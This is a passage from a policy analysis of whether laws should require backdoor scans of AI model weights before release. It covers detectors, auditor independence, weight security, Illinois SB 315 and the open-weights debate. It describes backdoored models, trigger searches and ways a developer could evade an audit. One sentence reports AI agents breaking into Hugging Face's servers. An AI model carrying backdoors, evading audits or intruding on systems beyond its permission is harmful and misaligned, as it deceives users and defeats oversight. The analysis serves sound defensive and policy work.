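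4 × 29 + 299 = 415 models

This is affordable for adapters and small fine-tuned models. ProjectDiscovery's final training run cost about $8, and 415 runs at that price would cost about $3,300. The comparison is much harder for a new base model, because nobody could train 299 clean versions of a 400-billion-weight model from scratch.

TrojAI's collection is the closest thing to an official reference set, but Reese and colleagues list models with more than 7 billion weights among the areas the programme covered only partly or not at all. They also found that good reference models became harder to make as models grew. As a partial substitute, they describe training several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then looking for statistical discrepancies between the students and the suspect. This was one of TrojAI's most successful methods when there were few examples to learn from.

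The reference set also has to be varied. Many TrojAI detectors still worked after a change of architecture or training data but were extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the length of training, which an uploader can choose freely. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which supports the draft's requirement for an unrelated second test. However, the benefit of combining detectors was less consistent on models that NIST had held back.

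A public body would have to keep part of the test set secret, as NIST did, to prevent inventors from tuning their detectors to it and attackers from practising on it. It would also have to keep adding new kinds of backdoor. Otherwise a detector that caught 90 per cent of the backdoors of 2026 would still qualify in 2030, even if it missed newer kinds.

### Passing and failing

False alarms matter less for a mandate that covers a few large models than for a hub that scans every upload. If the rule covered 50 models a year and the false positive rate were 1 per cent, the laboratory would wrongly flag one model every two years. Even at 6 per cent, it would wrongly flag three a year, few enough for its staff to investigate by hand.

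The draft doesn't say what happens if a file fails both tests and nobody can explain why. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting a company correct factual errors and supply missing evidence before the auditor reaches a conclusion, but no developer can prove that its model has no backdoor. It would be fairer to block a release only when the laboratory has found misbehaviour that others can reproduce, for example by entering a trigger phrase. A bad suspicion score alone could lead to a published warning.

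If a model passes, many buyers will take "certified" to mean "safe". A bank might then give it access to a payment system that it would have kept closed to an uncertified model. The certificate should therefore state what the laboratory did and for how long. One of Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions makes its limits clear by beginning "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence". Reese and colleagues advise organisations to use several safeguards together, including provenance checks, filtering while the model runs, and monitoring for unusual behaviour.

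### Who would do the audits

Reese and colleagues call for a dedicated "AI Red Team" or a certification body to test models before organisations use them in critical systems. In ISO/IEC's terms, a certification body could be an independent third party, while a hospital's own red team is a second party because it has an interest in the result as the model's user. The recommendation covers only critical systems, so it is much narrower than a rule for every published model.

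Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to oversee them, modelled on the US board that supervises the auditors of listed companies. They worry that an auditor paid by the developer may expect a lenient report to bring more work, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. In other industries, auditors often have to keep each client below 10 or 15 per cent of their annual fees. At 10 per cent, an auditor needs at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire the same firm. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the limit for AI auditors might have to be higher.

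Qualified auditors are also scarce, and many of the people who know frontier models well own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit, but would let shareholders help if they disclosed their interest. A mandate that took effect before there were enough auditors would delay releases or encourage superficial audits.

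### When a certificate should lapse

Audits of companies usually happen on a regular schedule. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a voluntary scheme from an industry association, calls for independent assessments at least once a year and further audits after significant changes such as retraining.

A yearly audit makes sense for a company's procedures, which can deteriorate, but not for an unchanged weights file. Auditors should examine the weights again when the file changes, a better detector becomes available or there is a credible report of misbehaviour. Brundage and colleagues similarly want certificates to become invalid automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, but say there is no consensus yet on how large a change should require recertification.

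A changed digest is the only unambiguous trigger for repeating a weight audit, but it is too sensitive for a developer that updates its model every week. The law could allow a shorter test for planned changes, such as retraining on the developer's own data, and require the full procedure when the developer adds someone else's adapter or weights.

If a better detector finds a backdoor after release, hubs could use the digest to stop further downloads and warn users who check their files.

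### Keeping the weights secret

A mandatory audit would have to guard against theft even when the developer plans to publish the weights, because it could block the release and leave the weights secret.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) indicates how much protection such files need. It sets out 262 security controls against organised cybercriminals and insiders, covering 31 highly feasible routes of attack, and estimates that an organisation could put them in place in six to 12 months. Few small laboratories could afford to take part if every laboratory that received secret weights had to meet this standard. Without that requirement, though, thieves could target the least secure laboratory instead of the developer.

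The usual response is to have the auditor examine the weights where they are stored. SB 315 lets a developer restrict its auditors' notes and copies and require them to work on its premises. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the "clean rooms" that companies use to share confidential information during mergers. They also describe how Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested secure remote access, using protected areas of NVIDIA processors so that each side could keep its material from the other. That test covered only small systems not in commercial use.

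If the auditor works on the developer's machines, the developer might watch which triggers the auditor looks for or supply a different file from the one it will release. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the audited company cannot observe. If the developer later publishes the weights, anyone can easily expose a substitution by comparing the released file's digest with the certificate. For hosted models, whose users can't make that comparison, Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical signatures that would help an auditor confirm that the company is running the model it submitted.

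### Computing costs and levels of assurance

Some weight tests need surprisingly little computing. Running a model takes about 2P operations per token, where P is its number of weights. Suppose a trigger search tries 100,000 first tokens on 20 prompts each and processes 50 tokens every time. That makes 100 million tokens, so for a model with 8 billion weights the search takes

2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁸ = 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

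A processor running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second would finish the search in about 54 minutes. For a model with 405 billion weights, the search would take about 46 hours of processor time, although the laboratory would have to spread the model over many processors. Even if the real search were ten times slower, a company that could afford to train the model could afford to run it. A search for longer or more abstract triggers could take far more computation, as could a tampering test with hundreds of fine-tuning runs.

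Staff time and access cost more. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI companies. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026. The last column applies their access levels to weight tests.

| Level | Access the auditor needs | Length and cost | When it might be feasible | Weight tests it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of the model, the scores behind each next word, some internal information | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Already | None that need the full weights |
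| 2, moderate | Partial access to internals, samples of training data and logs, staff interviews | Months, $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Some analysis of internal activity, depending on the access agreed |
| 3, high | Full access to all models, training data, detailed records and staff | Several years, several million dollars a year | Early 2027 at best | All kinds |
| 4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections of hardware and sites at short notice | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Late 2027 at best | All kinds, with checks for deliberate deception |

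Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither level guarantees access to the full weights, so an audit could follow the recommendation without scanning them.

The prices are a poor guide to the cost of scanning an open model because they cover the examination of a company, including its staff, computing and decisions. A laboratory can download an open model and scan it without interviewing anyone, which costs less because it covers much less. The wider scope is useful because an auditor who checks one well-behaved model may miss a riskier version elsewhere in the company, and parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

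### What Illinois requires

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the most advanced US example of a compulsory AI audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third comprehensive state law on frontier AI. It follows the template of the California and New York laws but also requires an independent audit.

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to check its compliance. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor and developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation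 and $3 million for each later one.

The audit in SB 315 checks whether the developer complies with its duties, which include following its own framework. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. SB 315 mentions model weights mainly as something to protect. A framework has to describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer, so an auditor might inspect passwords and access logs without analysing the weights themselves.

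The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. If a developer's framework promised a backdoor scan before every release, the auditor would have a good argument for seeing the results and perhaps the weights. That argument would be much weaker if the framework promised only output tests, so a developer that wants a simple audit has a reason to promise less.

The audit timing in Illinois's SB 315 also doesn't suit an open release. SB 315 requires a transparency report before or when a model comes out, but the audit is annual and does not have to precede release, so a developer could publish a model in February and have its audit in November. California and New York do not require independent audits. The EU's Annex VII provides access to parameters for some high-risk systems, as a last resort. The Illinois rules on independence and working on the developer's premises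 would be useful in a weight-audit law, but the law would still need its own test and a requirement to complete the audit before publication.

### The July letter on open weights

A law that required a clean scan before release would block some open models, at least for a time. Many companies objected to such restrictions in July 2026. By then Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had nearly matched the performance of the best US models at a much lower cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing US research.

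Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter dated 24 July that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace. But they argue that prohibition is the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and because many outsiders can examine an open model and find its flaws.

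Some evidence supports the point about defenders. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate, because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified the work as an attack. The point about outside examination is weaker for backdoors. Publishing the weights lets outsiders scan them, but someone still has to do it, and detectors miss many kinds of trigger.

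The signatories ask policymakers to fund shared evaluation frameworks, which could include a reference set for weight tests. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A compulsory backdoor scan would be hard to justify by that standard while the public evidence consists of demonstrations by researchers.

Anthropic did not sign, and in a reply on 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He doubts that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers, citing biology, where a defence against a new virus could take years to produce. On this view, testing should establish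 how risky a model is before anyone decides whether openness makes it safer.

This is a stronger case for tampering tests than for backdoor scans. Fine-tuning can show what a capable model could help an attacker do, and only capable models need that test. Exempting less capable models would leave out many of the models in which researchers have planted backdoors. Amodei also says testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from open models.

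### Starting with provenance or proportionality

A legislator could require signatures before any scan, in line with Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice to establish a model's provenance before examining its behaviour. The Cloud Security Alliance already asks auditors to verify that developers sign their weights, track versions and validate the files before use. A signature check takes little compute and needs no reference set. It would also make the draft's clause on files workable, since a certificate is of little use to someone who cannot match it to a file. But a provenance rule alone would not address backdoors planted before signing.

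Others would scale the amount of testing to the risk. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, explain that EU law requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. A measure is suitable if it reaches a minimum level of effectiveness, necessary if no equally effective alternative is less restrictive, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

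Scanning a small model for backdoors triggered by fixed phrases could meet the standard of suitability, since detectors have found many of them. The same scan would be harder to justify for a model with 400 billion weights, because nobody has measured its accuracy at that size. A scan would be unnecessary if the only concern were that somebody had replaced the original file, because a signature would reveal that. The balance also depends on how the model is used. A week's delay might be excessive for the recipe adapter but reasonable for a model that controls hospital equipment. Mougán and colleagues note that regulators have some discretion in these judgements, so a court would not necessarily demand a precise calculation.

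### Four ways to require or encourage a test

A legal mandate is one of several ways to use a weight test.

| Design | Who has to act | What a bad result leads to | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The developer, before release | A delayed or cancelled release | It can stop a harmful file before anyone downloads it | It depends most on the test being accurate |
| Reporting duty | The developer, at release | A published result | It shows who tests and how | Users may ignore the result |
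| Purchasing condition | The buyer and its supplier | The buyer chooses another model | It can cover models from any country | It protects only that buyer and its customers |
| Voluntary standard | Anyone who adopts it | Whatever the organisation decides | Experts can revise it quickly | Careless and malicious developers can ignore it |

A mandatory audit would be easiest to run for a few very large models, whose makers are known companies with money to pay an auditor, but there is little evidence that backdoor detectors work on models of that size. The detectors have done best on adapters and small models, which are far more numerous and often come from people known only by a username. Tampering tests have less of this problem because they don't need to recognise a hidden backdoor, so a mandate for tampering tests on the most capable open models would be easier to defend than one for backdoor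 scans.

A reporting duty would require much less confidence in the detectors. Illinois could add two lines to the transparency report it already requires, one for the digest of each published file and one for the weight tests the developer ran. A developer that ran no tests would have to write "none", so it could not avoid embarrassment by skipping the tests. SB 315 already requires part of the report in a machine-readable format, and a hub could display these lines beside the download button. The duty would still not cover small developers unless the legislature lowered the thresholds.

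Buyers can act on weaker evidence than a regulator can. A government agency that sees a high suspicion score can choose another model without proving the first is malicious, and a false alarm loses the developer one sale rather than blocking the release. The agency can also apply an audit condition to a foreign model or an anonymous adapter, whose maker it could not easily fine. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public purchasing, particularly for health and defence, which fits TrojAI's call for tests before critical use. The condition should cover the file the agency will run, so in the example, an agency planning to use the 4-bit version would have to ask for a test of that version.

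All of these designs need someone to write the test procedure. A voluntary standard could provide it, including the reference set, the accepted error rates and the rules for quantised copies. An agency could then cite the standard by name and version in a contract, and a legislator could refer to it in a reporting duty. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines cover part of this. They call for signed weights and for security tests that include poisoning, but they do not specify a detector or a pass mark for the poisoning tests.
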